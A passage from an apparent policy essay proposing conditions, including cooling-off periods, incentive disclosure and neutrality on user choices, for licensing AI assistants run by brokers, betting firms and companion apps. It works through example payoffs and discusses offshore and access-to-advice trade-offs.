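1. **Time to think.** In place of the 90-day minimum term, an assistant would have to wait for a set period, perhaps a week, before suggesting another paid decision to a user who had just lost money or asked to stop.
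2. **A public file.** In place of a prospectus, the operator would publish how it earns money and what goals and training rewards it has given the assistant, and a regulator would approve the document.
3. **No gain from a bad result.** The operator, its group and anyone it shares income with would earn the same whether the advice turned out well or badly for the user. Disclosed charges would still be allowed.

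Any operator could meet the first two conditions by changing its behaviour. The third depends on the business model, and as ESMA wrote it, it lets a firm earn fees by encouraging constant trading. That was less of a problem for a product that lasted at least 90 days. An adviser can raise the subject of trading every day, so the test needs a fourth condition:

4. **No gain from the choice.** The operator would earn the same whether or not the user followed the advice.

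The table applies the last two conditions to four operators. The brokers' client is considering a $100,000 position in gold at a fee rate of 0.05%, and the price of gold then moves 1%. The bettor stakes $20 to win $18. The companion's subscriber pays $10 a month, of which the company spends $6 on generating the replies.

| Operator and advice | Operator earns if it turns out well for the user | If it turns out badly | If the user declines | Condition 3 | Condition 4 |
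|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhedged broker: "Buy gold" | −$950 | $1,050 | $0 | Fails | Fails |
| Fully hedged, fee-only broker: "Buy gold" | $50 | $50 | $0 | Passes | Fails |
| Betting firm: "Place the bet" | −$18 | $20 | $0 | Fails | Fails |
| Subscription companion: "Stay another month" | $4 | $4 | $0 | Passes | Fails |

All four fail the last condition, so using it as a licence requirement would rule out almost every commercial assistant. It makes more sense as a limit on subjects. A fee-only broker's assistant could explain why the price of gold is moving, or compare two trades that carry the same fee, but it couldn't encourage a client to trade. A companion could talk about anything but would have to respond neutrally when a user says goodbye or asks to cancel. The unhedged broker and the betting firm also fail the third condition, so their assistants could explain fees, statements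 and withdrawals but would have to leave advice to someone else.

Changing how a firm charges can reverse its incentive. If a subscriber to a companion app chats so much that the replies cost more than the monthly fee, the company would gain if they left. A fully hedged broker that charges a flat monthly fee would save on hedging costs each time a client decided not to trade. This conflict is milder because most clients in that business lose money, but it could hurt a client who urgently needs to close a position.

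The third condition must also apply to each client separately, because a broker whose clients' bets cancel out still gains if its assistant talks one of them into a mistake.

### Almost every seller gains from someone's regret

If a conflict of interest exists whenever a firm gains from a choice the buyer regrets, nearly every business has one. Gyms profit from members who never come, and shops profit from exercise bikes that go unused. Strict rules for all these businesses would be absurd. The SEC's critics made a version of this argument, and the results for condition 4 support them.

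One way to decide which firms the rules should cover is to ask whether a firm would still make money if every customer got what they came for. A bike shop would, and so would a fee-only broker and probably a companion app. An unhedged broker that made its money from clients' losing trades wouldn't, because its clients come to make money. Betting firms are harder to classify because they couldn't survive if all their customers won, but some customers come for the excitement and regard their losses as the price of it.

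The assistant's role also matters. A shopper knows that the salesperson praising a bike works for the shop, and can inspect the bike. Someone who asks a broker's assistant whether to stop trading can't easily check the answer, and may have told the assistant things they wouldn't tell a salesperson. Strict duties are easiest to justify when the firm needs its customers to fail and its assistant claims to be on their side. For the gym and the bike shop, the ordinary law against deception is probably enough.

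### Offshore firms and people without advice

Like leverage caps, strict rules for assistants could push users to offshore brokers, whose assistants might have no limits. AI developers may have more power over these brokers than regulators do, because a developer can cut off a broker that uses Claude or GPT, though not one that runs an open-weight model.

The other danger is that cautious firms stop offering help. According to Mills, only 9% of British consumers use traditional financial advice, and £300 billion sits in accounts that pay little interest. Britain banned commission on most retail investment advice at the end of 2012, and some firms then stopped serving people with small savings, though how much the ban contributed is disputed. Bad advice can also be better than none. In the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, small investors mostly chose badly without a chatbot and did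 much better when a chatbot happened to promote the right provider.

People who lose access to a bank's or broker's assistant may turn to general-purpose tools instead. The Mills survey found that about 26% of British consumers trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. Such a tool may have no financial stake in the trade, but its users have no formal route to compensation if the advice is bad.

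This is a good argument against banning assistants across all of finance. It is much weaker for binary options and highly leveraged CFDs, where clients are usually better off without encouragement to trade. A regulator could begin with the firms that gain directly from losses, require them to keep a holdout group of clients without the assistant, and see whether those clients trade less, lose less or move to another broker.
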